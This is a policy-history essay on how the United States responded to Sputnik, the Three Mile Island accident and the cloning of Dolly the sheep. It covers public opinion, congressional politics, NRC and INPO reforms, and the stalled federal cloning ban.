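Accounts of Sputnik usually say that it terrified the American public. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* describes a "Pearl Harbor" effect on public opinion. In October 1957 the US Information Agency, which tracked opinion abroad, reported "near-hysteria" in the United States, according to a summary published by NASA.

Surveys taken at the time don't suggest that Sputnik alarmed most Americans. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, collected them for a government seminar, recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), and published his argument in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1960. In one national survey, 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. Gallup interviewed people in Washington and Chicago,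 and only half saw a blow to American prestige. In Minnesota, 65% thought the country could launch its own satellite within 30 days. Michael concluded that any trauma was in Washington, where officials mistook the volume of news coverage for public alarm.

Claude Robinson's survey, which Cornell University Press cites, had similar results. It found that 95% of Americans knew about Sputnik, but 40% had dismissed it without serious thought. About 80% believed that the country was at least even with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. The survey may not be independent evidence, since Robinson had founded Opinion Research Corporation, which produced Michael's national figures, and the two sets of numbers are suspiciously close.

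Some of the calm came from ignorance. In Baltimore, only about 17% had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and the many articles published after the launch barely changed that. A person who thinks the Navy can match Sputnik within a month isn't frightened, but would be if better informed. The reporter Samuel Lubell, after interviewing people in New Jersey, thought he detected misgivings behind their apparent lack of concern. None of these pollsters asked people to rank Sputnik against the recession or the school desegregation crisis in Little Rock, so their polls are better evidence of low concern than of low salience. Since 95% of people had heard of Sputnik, it had clearly got their attention, at least briefly.

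Historians have moved towards Michael's view. Robert Divine's *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993) accepted that the country was alarmed, and argued that Eisenhower was right to refuse extreme measures but failed to convince Americans that all was well. Yanek Mieczkowski argued in 2013 that most people never panicked and that politicians and journalists had generated the crisis. Reviewing his book in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment*, Wang (2016) finds his case for "a press and political panic" rather convincing. Mieczkowski's account is the better reading of the polls. The Information Agency's report is weak evidence against it, because the report was an informal analysis made within two weeks of the launch and may repeat the mistake Michael described.

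Democrats had electoral motives for pressing the issue. Charles Brewton, a former Senate aide, told Johnson's adviser George Reedy that it could "clobber the Republicans" and make Johnson president. Senator Stuart Symington, another likely presidential candidate for 1960, called Sputnik proof of growing Communist superiority in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's budgets. Reedy advised Johnson to avoid partisanship and present the facts. This was more effective, since Republicans on the subcommittee then signed its report, making it unanimous.

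Still, Johnson and the press were working with a real event. The Soviet Union did have a more powerful rocket, and neither Johnson nor the press caused Sputnik 2 or the Vanguard explosion that followed. They probably determined how long Washington stayed alarmed and which remedies it favoured. It is much less likely that they could have created the alarm from nothing, since Symington had complained about missiles before the launch without causing a similar reaction.

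### What Eisenhower's resistance changed

Eisenhower had evidence that would have undercut his critics. U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and their pictures showed him that it had made no preparations to deploy long-range missiles. He would not reveal the flights, so he could only ask people to trust him. At a press conference on October 9, he said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", but admitted that he wished the United States were further ahead with missiles. His chief of staff dismissed the matter as "outer space basketball", which made the White House seem complacent.

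A secret report made Eisenhower's position worse. In April 1957, months before Sputnik, he had appointed the Gaither Committee to study fallout shelters. The committee went well beyond that question, and in November it warned that Soviet missiles might leave American bombers almost completely vulnerable by 1959. Its most urgent measures would have added $3–5 billion a year to defence spending for five years. The findings leaked to the press within weeks.

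Defence spending rose by about $2 billion, which Cornell University Press suggests could count as a victory for Eisenhower. That seems a little generous, since the panel's figure was a wish list and nobody knows what Congress would have approved under a president more willing to spend. But he probably kept the total down. His effect on education is harder to see. He wanted a temporary programme and preferred loans, but the House removed the scholarships, which his own administration had proposed. He gave way on both the civilian space agency and the space council. His resistance limited missile spending but did much less to stop new institutions.

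### Spending on a technology and restricting it

Sputnik opened a window for promoting a technology. Taxpayers, few of whom would notice their share of the cost, funded programs that benefited universities, laboratories and military contractors. Mieczkowski points out that scientists and the defence industry encouraged the alarm because they saw a chance to get more government money. The people Congress relied on for technical advice therefore often stood to gain from the laws they recommended.

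Many of the people who support a law promoting a technology would oppose one restricting it. Companies that would lose a product know what is at stake, and they can dispute the evidence, demand exemptions or wait for attention to fade. The Chamber of Commerce opposed the education act, but its members faced higher taxes and a principle they disliked, and none would have had to close a business. Foreign rivalry also favoured promoting technology over restricting it, because building fewer rockets was not a plausible response to a Soviet rocket.

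The closest thing to a restriction in 1958 was that the armed services lost programmes, and even that met resistance. The Space Act allowed the president to transfer military projects to NASA, but the Army did not agree to give up von Braun's team until 1959.

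## Three Mile Island and the repair of a failed regulator

Three Mile Island led to new rules that the nuclear industry would have to pay for, unlike Sputnik, which led to new money for universities and contractors. The industry still accepted most of the rules and added some of its own.

The Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had two reactors. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the second reactor's steam generators failed, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They cut back the emergency water because another instrument suggested that the cooling system was getting too full. The core overheated,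 and engineers who examined it years later concluded that about half of it had melted.

Very little radiation escaped. The two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency responsible for reactor safety. It puts the maximum possible dose at the plant's boundary below 100 millirem. On the third day, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, but more than 100,000 people fled, according to *Panic at Three Mile Island* on the engineering history site ETHW. Twelve days before the accident, Columbia Pictures had released *The China Syndrome*, a thriller in which a physicist warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania"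 uninhabitable.

In *Three Mile Island*, Walker (2004) argues that officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known the core had melted. (Walker was the NRC's historian, but he writes that it placed no restrictions on the book.) The main harm to health was severe, short-lived stress. A University of Pittsburgh team that followed 32,135 people living within five miles found virtually no difference between observed and expected cancers up to 1998. Researchers in North Carolina had argued in 1997 that leukaemia and lung cancer had increased, but the Pittsburgh data are better because they include people's medical histories and where they were after the accident.

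### The Kemeny Commission

The NRC's reputation soon suffered too. It had taped its closed meetings during the crisis, and when Congress demanded the transcripts, a congressman's staff gave them to reporters. In one, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and Thornburgh to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

In April, President Carter appointed 12 people and gave them six months to explain the accident, judge the utility and the regulator, and recommend changes. The White House avoided anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny, reported on October 30. It took no position on whether the country should keep building reactors.

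The commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, but that people throughout the system had failed. Operators' training had not prepared them for several small faults at once. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. People who could have prevented the accident had also ignored warnings. In 1977, a relief valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator stopped the leak in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, then urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The company still hadn't done so thirteen months later, when the accident happened at Three Mile Island.

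Congress had created the NRC in 1974 because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, was both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. The Kemeny Commission found that, despite this separation, the NRC was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it neglected overall safety, and that some of its senior staff still thought like promoters. The commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency.

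The White House endorsed 38 of the 44 recommendations, but not the one to put a single administrator in charge of the regulator. Carter's advisers thought a single administrator would make safety decisions more political, and they knew the key members of Congress opposed the idea. In December, Carter proposed strengthening the chairman's powers instead, and replaced Hendrie as chairman. The report did not recommend a halt to new construction permits, because the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority on the commission that wrote it. Opponents of nuclear power had wanted such a halt for years, and the accident gave them their best chance. But oil prices had risen sharply that year and Americans were worried about petrol supplies, so Carter said the country did not have "the luxury of abandoning nuclear power".

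### What the NRC changed

The NRC had begun its own investigations before the Kemeny Commission reported. It spent $3 million on the largest and hired an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to lead it. In January 1980 Rogovin's group described the NRC as an organisation "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all". The NRC had funded the inquiry and many of its staff had worked on it, so the criticism is hard to dismiss as an attack by opponents.

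In the autumn of 1979, the NRC stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences while it decided what to change. It allowed low-power testing again in February 1980 and issued its first full-power licence since the accident that August. The pause probably made utilities more cooperative, because a company paying interest on a nearly finished reactor had good reason to accept new requirements if that meant getting its licence sooner.

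In May 1980, the NRC combined the recommendations from the investigations into one action plan. Some of the changes were cheap and quick. The NRC installed direct telephone lines to every operating plant, required instruments that showed whether a relief valve was really open, and set up an office to look for patterns in reports of small faults. It also tightened the licensing of senior operators and made more use of simulators in their training. Other parts of the plan took years, such as deciding how to assess a plant's management or how much risk is acceptable.

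Few of these ideas were new. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations of the accident, found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. The NRC had started stationing inspectors at some plants in 1977, and after the accident it stationed them at all plants. This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts, except that the proposals came largely from engineers and officials whose warnings had not been acted on. The best-known campaigners, such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, got much less of what they wanted.

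The NRC could leave a safety problem officially "resolved" for years without checking that anyone had fixed it. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 389 high-priority safety improvements in the 1990s that operators said they had made but the NRC had not verified. Another 76 still had not been made at 62 or more plants. Not all of these improvements came from the accident, so the figures don't show what share of the action plan utilities ignored.

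### Emergency plans and the local veto

Before the accident, emergency planning focused on a small zone around each plant. The zone at Three Mile Island had a two-mile radius, but during the crisis NRC officials discussed evacuating people up to 20 miles away. The Kemeny Commission found that the surrounding communities had almost no detailed plans.

In July 1979, the NRC began to write stricter rules for emergency planning. It settled on a zone of about 10 miles in which people might need to shelter or leave, and one of about 50 miles in which officials would have to watch for contaminated food. A joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had recommended both distances in December 1978, so the NRC already had a usable draft. In August 1980, it ruled that no new plant could get an operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan.

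The rule depended on states and counties, which would have to carry out any evacuation. Members of Congress warned that a local government could now block a reactor by refusing to plan. In July 1979, senators proposed letting the NRC write plans for uncooperative states, but the Senate narrowly rejected the idea three times as federal interference in state business.

The warning proved right at Shoreham, a nearly completed plant on Long Island. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that nobody could safely evacuate the surrounding area and refused to take part in emergency planning. The NRC changed its rules in 1987 so that it could approve a utility's own plan, but in 1989 Shoreham's owner agreed to give up the plant, which had never operated commercially. The 1980 rule had given opponents of nuclear power a new venue, which helped them more at Shoreham than any of the national reforms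 did.

### How INPO works

Within two weeks of the accident, the chief executives of the nuclear utilities formed a committee. Before the Kemeny Commission had reported, they decided to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they formally founded in December 1979. It started work the next month with $11 million a year from the utilities and plans for a staff of 200.

The executives had two motives. The first was that an accident at any plant could ruin every company that owned a reactor, so even a well-run utility had a financial interest in how its neighbours ran their plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this shared risk. The executives also hoped to limit what Walker quotes them as calling the "intrusion of government" into their management. The NRC had started to look at how utilities were run, and the executives preferred to have their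 own organisation do it.

INPO sets standards for running a plant and sends teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, to inspect against them. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, it was inspecting all 104 American reactors every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO rates each plant and shares the rating with the other utilities' chief executives but not with the public. An executive whose plant has done badly therefore has to face a room full of people whose companies depend on its performance, an approach that a scholar quoted by Walker called "management by embarrassment".

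A bad INPO rating can embarrass a utility's chief executive, and it also costs the utility money. The utilities insure their plants through a mutual company that requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

INPO cannot shut a plant down, though. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were routinely sleeping on duty, and closed it for two years. INPO then pressed the owner's board to replace the company's chief executive and other senior managers, and the board did. A regulator would have found it hard to demand those dismissals, but INPO probably could not have obtained them while the plant was running and earning money.

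The commission that investigated the oil spill considered a similar body for drilling companies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reported that the commission thought a government agency could never match an industry's technical knowledge, but that industry inspections should supplement strong government regulation. Greenpeace objected that INPO "has no public transparency" and had failed to prevent a near miss at Davis-Besse in 2002. Acid from leaking coolant there had eaten through the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

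The first objection is hard to answer. Secrecy probably makes executives more honest with each other, but it also means outsiders have to take much of INPO's success on trust. Davis-Besse shows that two sets of inspectors can fail at the same plant, but it is weaker evidence against INPO in particular, because the NRC also missed the corrosion and had allowed the owner to postpone an inspection.

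### Did reactors become safer?

The available measures of reactor performance and safety improved a great deal. Walker reports that American reactors produced 50–60% of their possible output in the 1970s and about 70% a decade later. From the mid-1980s, there were also fewer emergency shutdowns and safety system failures, and workers received less radiation. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had advised the Kemeny Commission, predicted that a severe accident would breach a reactor's containment within ten years unless the country was very lucky, but no such accident occurred in that time.

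Credit is harder to assign because the NRC's rules, INPO's inspections and the operators' growing experience all affected the same plants at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Rees called self-regulation a surprising success, but a study of INPO alone can't rule out that the NRC would have achieved as much without it. The absence of a severe accident is only modest evidence, since such accidents were rare before 1979 too. More frequent events, such as emergency shutdowns, are better evidence.

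*Uranium Triangle* (2022) is named for the friendly politics and regulation behind the nuclear industry's policy monopoly after 1954. It finds that breaking up the monopoly made plants safer, but it treats the idea that the 1979 accident was decisive as a popular impression. That seems right about the politics, because Congress had split up the Atomic Energy Commission five years earlier. But the Kemeny Commission's findings suggest that the split changed the NRC's name and legal duties faster than its habits, and that the accident forced it to change them.

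The strictness of enforcement varied over time. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, enforcement tightened after 1979, but a Republican Congress attacked it in the 1990s.

### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors years before Three Mile Island, the accident that people often say ended reactor building in the United States. They ordered 23 in 1971, 39 in 1972 and a record 44 in 1973, but only 11 in total from 1975 to 1978. By late 1975 they had postponed 122 of the 191 reactors they had planned or started, and cancelled nine. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

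The oil crisis that began in the autumn of 1973 hurt nuclear power, although the industry at first expected it to help. It raised the price of fuel for utilities' other plants, which left the utilities with less money to invest, and it worsened inflation, which made borrowing more expensive. A recession then slowed the growth in demand for electricity, which experts had expected to continue at 7% a year or more. Utilities postponed coal plants too, but reactors were affected more because a larger share of their cost comes before they produce any power. In March 1978, a year before the accident, *Business Week* suggested that the nuclear industry might collapse within ten years.

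Opposition also played a part before 1979. Lawsuits and licensing challenges had delayed some plants, and by one estimate press coverage of nuclear power had grown by 400% between 1972 and 1976. The effect of this opposition is hard to separate from the economics, because a delay costs more when interest rates are high.

The accident made all of this worse. The NRC's new requirements delayed reactors already under construction and raised their cost, and record interest rates in the early 1980s made each month of delay more expensive. Utilities also learned that an accident could be a financial disaster for a plant's owner even if it hardly hurt anyone outside. Removing the damaged reactor's fuel took until 1990, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. One industry leader said no executive would order a reactor "unless he wanted to be certified or committed". By early 1985, utilities had cancelled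 28 more plants, some almost finished.

Reactor construction continued after the accident. When the Kemeny Commission reported, 72 reactors were operating and another 92 had construction permits. By 1990 about 110 were operating. But interest in starting new ones had disappeared, and the NRC did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012.

Without the accident, utilities would probably still have ordered few or no reactors in the early 1980s, since demand was weak and borrowing was expensive. Some of the cancelled plants might have been finished, and orders might have recovered later in the decade, although the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 makes that doubtful. France used the same general type of reactor, but its state-owned utility could borrow and build on the government's behalf, and it kept building through the 1980s. A frightening accident abroad was evidently not enough to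 stop a programme with secure finance and political support.

### Public opinion before and after

Walker cites two pairs of national polls that asked similar questions before and after the accident. The later polls took place within eight days of it.

| Question | Before | April 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve of building more nuclear plants (*New York Times*–CBS) | 69% (July 1977) | 46% |
| Approve of building one in your community (*New York Times*–CBS) | 55% (July 1977) | 38% |
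| Support building more nuclear plants (Harris) | 57% (October 1978) | 52% |

Support fell from 69% to 46% in the *New York Times*–CBS polls, but the two polls were 21 months apart, and some of the fall may have come before the accident. In the Harris polls, which were six months apart, support fell by only five points. Their wording differed, so this doesn't prove that the accident had a small effect. Still, quoting only the *New York Times*–CBS drop probably exaggerates the accident's effect.

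Even in April 1979, most Americans did not want to give up nuclear power. In a Gallup poll that month, 63% said it was at least somewhat important to build more plants, and 65% opposed closing the existing ones. This helps explain why Carter could accept stricter safety rules and refuse a long moratorium. Neither question measured salience, but on May 6 between 65,000 and 75,000 people rallied in Washington in the largest American protest against nuclear power up to then.

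Near the plant, trust in officials fell more slowly. In early April 1979, 69% of residents approved of the government's handling of the accident, but by the following March only 32% did. In between, they read the NRC's transcripts and two damning reports on the agency. They were also angry that the NRC was considering releasing radioactive krypton from the damaged reactor so that workers could enter. At a meeting in March 1980, residents shouted "liar" and "murderer" at NRC staff. Thornburgh asked the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the industry's best-known critics, for a second opinion. Its experts agreed that the gas would do no physical harm, and the release went ahead that summer without serious trouble.

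The plant's undamaged reactor was shut for refuelling when the accident happened, and the NRC kept it closed for more than six years. A residents' group persuaded a federal appeals court in 1982 that the NRC had to consider the psychological effects of restarting the reactor, but the Supreme Court overturned the ruling the next year. The reactor restarted in October 1985, and about 50 people came to protest.

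## Dolly the sheep and the US cloning ban that never passed

Congress failed to ban human cloning after Dolly, even though hardly any Americans supported it. The NRC had tightened its rules on nuclear power after Three Mile Island while many Americans still supported the technology. In a February 1997 ABC poll, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, 87% said that human cloning should not be allowed. In Gallup polls, 88% said cloning humans was morally wrong in 2001, and 86% said so in May 2026.

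### How scientists made Dolly

Almost every cell in a sheep's body contains a full set of the animal's genes, but an udder cell uses only some of them. Before Dolly, biologists did not know whether the genes in an adult cell could still produce a whole animal. They had tried it in frogs by moving the nucleus, the part of a cell that holds most of its genes, from an adult cell into an egg. The eggs grew into tadpoles, but none became adult frogs.

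*Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997) describes how researchers at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, cloned a sheep from an adult cell. They took udder cells from a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe and deprived them of nutrients for five days to stop them dividing. They then removed the genetic material from unfertilised eggs of another breed, the Scottish Blackface. An electric pulse fused each egg with an udder cell and started it developing as if a sperm had fertilised it. Biologists call this method somatic cell nuclear transfer, because a somatic cell is any body cell other than an egg or sperm.

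The team fused 277 eggs, of which 29 grew into embryos that could be transferred to surrogate ewes. One of the 13 surrogates became pregnant, and Dolly was born on July 5, 1996. She looked like a Finn Dorset, and her DNA matched that of the udder cells at all four sites in the genome that the team tested. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006) gives 277 as the number of embryos transferred, but that is the number of fused eggs.

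Wilmut and colleagues wrote about livestock and basic biology, not people. Roslin's commercial partner, PPL Therapeutics, hoped to breed flocks of sheep with medicines in their milk. But McKie's *Scientists clone adult sheep* (1997) broke the story in the *Observer* on February 23, four days before the scientific paper came out. McKie predicted that "the prospect of cloning people" would attract the most attention, and pointed out that a sheep is a complex mammal, so the method could in theory work on humans. Three days after McKie's article, Cornwell's *The spectre of a human clone* (1997) reported that the news had dominated American television.

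Roslin had already cloned two sheep, Megan and Morag, from embryo cells. They made news around the world in 1996 but did not prompt a presidential inquiry, most likely because a clone of an embryo doesn't copy anyone people know. Dolly was cloned from an adult, so newspaper readers could immediately imagine copies of a dictator, a dead child or themselves.

### The bioethics commission's 90 days

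On February 24, President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of doctors, scientists, ethicists and lawyers, to report on cloning within 90 days. On March 4 he barred federal agencies from paying for the cloning of human beings and asked privately funded scientists to hold off.

The order stopped very little research. Since 1996, the Dickey Amendment had already prohibited the health department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. In remarks published by the White House (1997), Clinton said the existing restrictions had loopholes, and his order extended the restrictions to other departments. In the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*, Harold Varmus, director of the National Institutes of Health, said Clinton wanted to reassure the public and give the commission "time to think things through".

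The National Bioethics Advisory Commission presented its report on June 9, about two weeks late. It concluded that trying to create a child by Dolly's method was morally unacceptable for the time being, because it was too dangerous for the fetus and the child. Its members took other objections seriously, such as harm to a cloned child's sense of individuality, but thought the country needed more time to debate them. They recommended a federal law against creating a child this way, whether with public or private money. They wanted the law to expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, because their main objection was about safety and the evidence on that could change. They also wanted it to leave other research alone.

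The commission mostly avoided the question of whether scientists should create cloned embryos for research. It reasoned that destroying an embryo raises the same ethical issues however the embryo was made, and that other bodies had already examined those issues at length. This was a sensible way to finish an ethics report in three months, but Congress later split over that question.

Clinton sent Congress a bill the same day. Its ban would have lasted five years, with a fine of $250,000 or twice the offender's gain, whichever was larger. No member introduced it that year. Several members already had their own bills, including one from Representative Vernon Ehlers, a Michigan Republican, that banned human cloning in one sentence and set a maximum penalty of $5,000. A second Ehlers bill dealt only with federal funding. The House Science Committee's version of it covered any use of the technique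 to produce an embryo, even if nobody intended to implant it. *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a survey from The New Atlantis, a journal that opposes all human cloning, reports that Congress changed the wording of the Dickey Amendment in 1997 to cover Dolly's method. This was a small change to an annual spending bill and did not affect private research.

### Why the rival bills blocked each other

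The issue might have faded if Richard Seed, a physicist from Illinois, had not announced at a Chicago symposium in December 1997 that he would clone people. On January 7, 1998, he told National Public Radio that he wanted to open a clinic before Congress could outlaw human cloning, and that four couples had volunteered (Wright, *Cloning*, 2004). Although he offered no proof that he could do it, Clinton called for a ban in his next radio address and again in his State of the Union speech. Between January and March, state legislators proposed 40 bills in 22 states (Kaeser, *Nationwide Human Cloning Ban Stymied as Impact Beyond Stated Goal Is Debated*, April 1998).

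The Senate's Republican leader, Trent Lott, wanted to pass a ban by mid-February. He chose a bill by Christopher Bond of Missouri and Bill Frist of Tennessee that would have permanently prohibited using Dolly's technique to create a human embryo for any purpose. Two Democrats, Dianne Feinstein of California and Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, offered a narrower bill that would have imposed a ten-year ban on implanting a cloned embryo in a woman's uterus and protected research.

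The difference mattered because of stem cells, unspecialised cells that can develop into many kinds of tissue. Scientists hoped to clone an embryo from a patient's own cell, take stem cells from it and grow tissue that the patient's immune system would accept. Taking the cells destroys the embryo. Supporters called the procedure therapeutic or research cloning to distinguish it from reproductive cloning, which aims to produce a baby. *The global governance of human cloning* points out that the distinction means little to people who believe human life begins at fertilisation, because for them both kinds create a human being.

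The Senate debated Lott's motion to take up the Bond–Frist bill on February 11, 1998. "We are all against human cloning," said Connie Mack, a Florida Republican who had survived cancer, in the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act* (1998). He then asked his colleagues to vote against the motion. Strom Thurmond, one of the most conservative senators, also opposed it, because his daughter had diabetes and he feared the bill would stop research that might help her. Bond answered that once laboratories had stocks of cloned embryos, nobody could ensure that doctors would not implant one. He also objected to a law that would let scientists create embryos but require them to destroy the embryos afterward.

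Feinstein complained that the bill was less than a week old, had not had a hearing and did not define its critical terms. She argued that there was no need to rush to pass a law, citing two measures that had been adopted because there was none, a moratorium that scientists were observing and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) claim that it had the power to prevent human cloning.

The motion needed 60 votes and failed, 42 to 54. The Christian Science Monitor's *No Ban on Cloning Of Humans, for Now* reported that more than 120 scientific and medical groups had backed the bill's opponents. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that the head of the biotechnology industry's association called the result "a substantial victory".

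Both sides wanted to ban cloning babies, but each preferred no law to the other side's law. Joel Brind, a biologist whose letter Bond read into the record, called a ban that allowed research cloning "worse than no legislation at all". Patient groups and biotechnology companies felt the same way about a ban that included research cloning. The Senate's 60-vote rule made it easy to keep the status quo.

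The House passed the broad ban, a bill by Florida Republican Dave Weldon, by 265 to 162 on July 31, 2001, with 63 Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against. President Bush backed the Senate version, but the following year California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans 'Appear Dead' in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* described senators as about evenly divided, with around 12 undecided. The Senate bill's sponsor, Sam Brownback of Kansas, tried to attach a cloning amendment to a terrorism insurance bill. Russo's *Cloning ban delayed* reported that the Senate blocked the amendment by voting 65 to 31 to limit debate.

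In December 2002, Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl but produced no evidence. Two months later, the House passed Weldon's ban again, by 241 to 155. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had first rejected a substitute that would have imposed a ten-year ban on reproductive cloning alone. The Senate again did nothing. In 2007 the House defeated a similar narrow ban by 213 to 204, with representatives who found cloning babies abhorrent among those voting against it.

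In 2001 Representative Brian Kerns, an Indiana Republican, proposed to outlaw cloning with the intention of implanting the resulting embryo. His bill would have met one of Bond's objections, because it did not require anyone to destroy an embryo, but it probably would not have broken the deadlock, because research cloning would still have been legal. The New Atlantis calls the proposal unique, but Clinton's 1997 bill had used almost the same wording.

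Both sides could cite polls in their favour. In January 2003, Gallup found that 59% wanted a complete ban on human cloning and 34% would allow it for research. On another Gallup question, 61% opposed cloning embryos for medical research, but 59% favoured cloning human organs for transplants. Many who favoured cloning organs presumably did not know that scientists expected to need cloned embryos to grow matched tissue.

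Congress had a draft law by June 1997 and agreed almost unanimously about the problem, but Kingdon's theory also requires a proposal to fit the values of those who must accept it, and neither version of the ban did. Americans had been fighting over embryo research since the first test-tube baby in 1978. A federal ethics board approved of funding it in 1979, but the government let the board lapse and for years funded none of this research. Anti-abortion groups, fertility doctors and patient organisations therefore already had lobbyists and fixed positions when Dolly appeared.

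### Who acted instead

Bodies that did respond to Dolly mostly found a way around the argument over embryos, or had already settled it.

| Date | Body | Measure | Effect on embryo research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1997 | California | Five-year ban on cloning a person | None |
| November 1997 | UNESCO | Non-binding declaration against reproductive cloning | None |
| January 1998 | Council of Europe | Treaty protocol against cloning human beings | Each country decides |
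| January 1998 | FDA | Claim that cloning a person requires its approval | None |
| December 2001 | United Kingdom | Crime to implant a cloned embryo | Regulator licenses it |
| March 2005 | UN General Assembly | Non-binding declaration against all human cloning | Condemned, in ambiguous terms |

California legislators introduced a cloning bill 16 days after the news of Dolly and passed it in September. The bill closely resembled the federal commission's recommendation. The Congressional Research Service counted 13 states with bans on reproductive cloning in force in April 2006. Six of these, including Michigan and the Dakotas, also banned cloning for research, while California and New Jersey expressly allowed it. These differences fit the explanation for the deadlock in Washington, because a side that clearly had the votes in a state could pass its own version there. When The New Atlantis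 surveyed the states, more than half had no cloning law.

Fertility doctors did not want 50 different state laws on cloning. A federal bill drafted by their professional society, dated January 1998, would have barred states from restricting cloning research. The draft is in the files of Clinton's Domestic Policy Council.

The FDA claimed authority over human cloning by reading an existing law broadly. Its acting commissioner, Michael Friedman, said that cloning a person was a form of cellular or genetic therapy, so anyone who wanted to try it had to apply to the agency first. The agency repeated the claim in letters to researchers and said it would refuse permission because of unresolved safety questions. Some legal scholars doubted that a cloned embryo could count as a drug, but the biotechnology industry and fertility doctors accepted the claim because they preferred the FDA to anything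 Congress was likely to write. In 2001 the agency investigated a Clonaid laboratory in West Virginia, which closed soon afterwards, so The New Atlantis is a little unfair to say that the FDA's 1998 letter led to no follow-up action. A better criticism is that the FDA judges safety, so it would have much weaker grounds for refusing if cloning ever became safe.

UNESCO and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, each had a finished or nearly finished document to which they could add a provision on cloning. UNESCO had been drafting a declaration on the human genome since 1993 and added a sentence on reproductive cloning. The Council of Europe had just completed a convention on biomedicine and attached a protocol that prohibits creating "a human being genetically identical to another human being" but lets each country define "human being". Governments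 that disagreed about embryos could therefore sign the same text, and 19 signed on the first day. The protocol binds only countries that ratify it, and neither Britain nor Germany has joined.

Britain had settled most of the argument over embryos in 1990, when Parliament allowed research on embryos up to 14 days old under licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. In January 2001 Parliament extended the permitted purposes to research on serious disease, which opened the way to research cloning. The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion party, argued in court that the 1990 act defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, so the regulator had no power over cloned embryos, which are made without it. The High Court agreed on November 15, 2001, so for the moment no British law prevented anyone from cloning a baby.

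The government had a new act in force 19 days later. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. It did not mention research. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, restoring the regulator's authority over cloned embryos. In 2004 the regulator licensed scientists in Newcastle to create cloned embryos.

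The British Parliament had passed essentially the same ban as Feinstein's in under three weeks. It surely helped that opponents of research cloning had already lost the earlier vote on embryos. But a British government with a large majority can also pass a short bill quickly on almost any subject, and it doesn't need the 60 votes out of 100 that the US Senate often requires to begin debate. The British case alone can't show which advantage mattered more.

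The UN had neither advantage. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, expecting quick agreement. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning research cloning too, and in November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. Negotiators later gave up on a treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration against all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", which lets a government argue that some forms are compatible. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, and Britain voted against. The declaration is not binding, and the 84 countries voted for it but did not ratify it, although The New Atlantis writes that they did.

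### Did the missing law matter?

The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person. Congress keeps renewing the Dickey Amendment, which bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Since 2004, Congress has also barred patents on human organisms. For a privately funded clinic in a state without a cloning law, the only legal obstacle would be the FDA's claim that it has authority over human cloning, which no court has tested.

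The gap has made little difference to human reproductive cloning so far, since nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. Seed never opened his clinic. Clonaid eventually claimed to have produced 13 cloned children but never released a genetic test. Panos Zavos, a fertility specialist in Kentucky, announced in January 2004 that he had implanted a cloned embryo, and said two weeks later that the pregnancy had failed.

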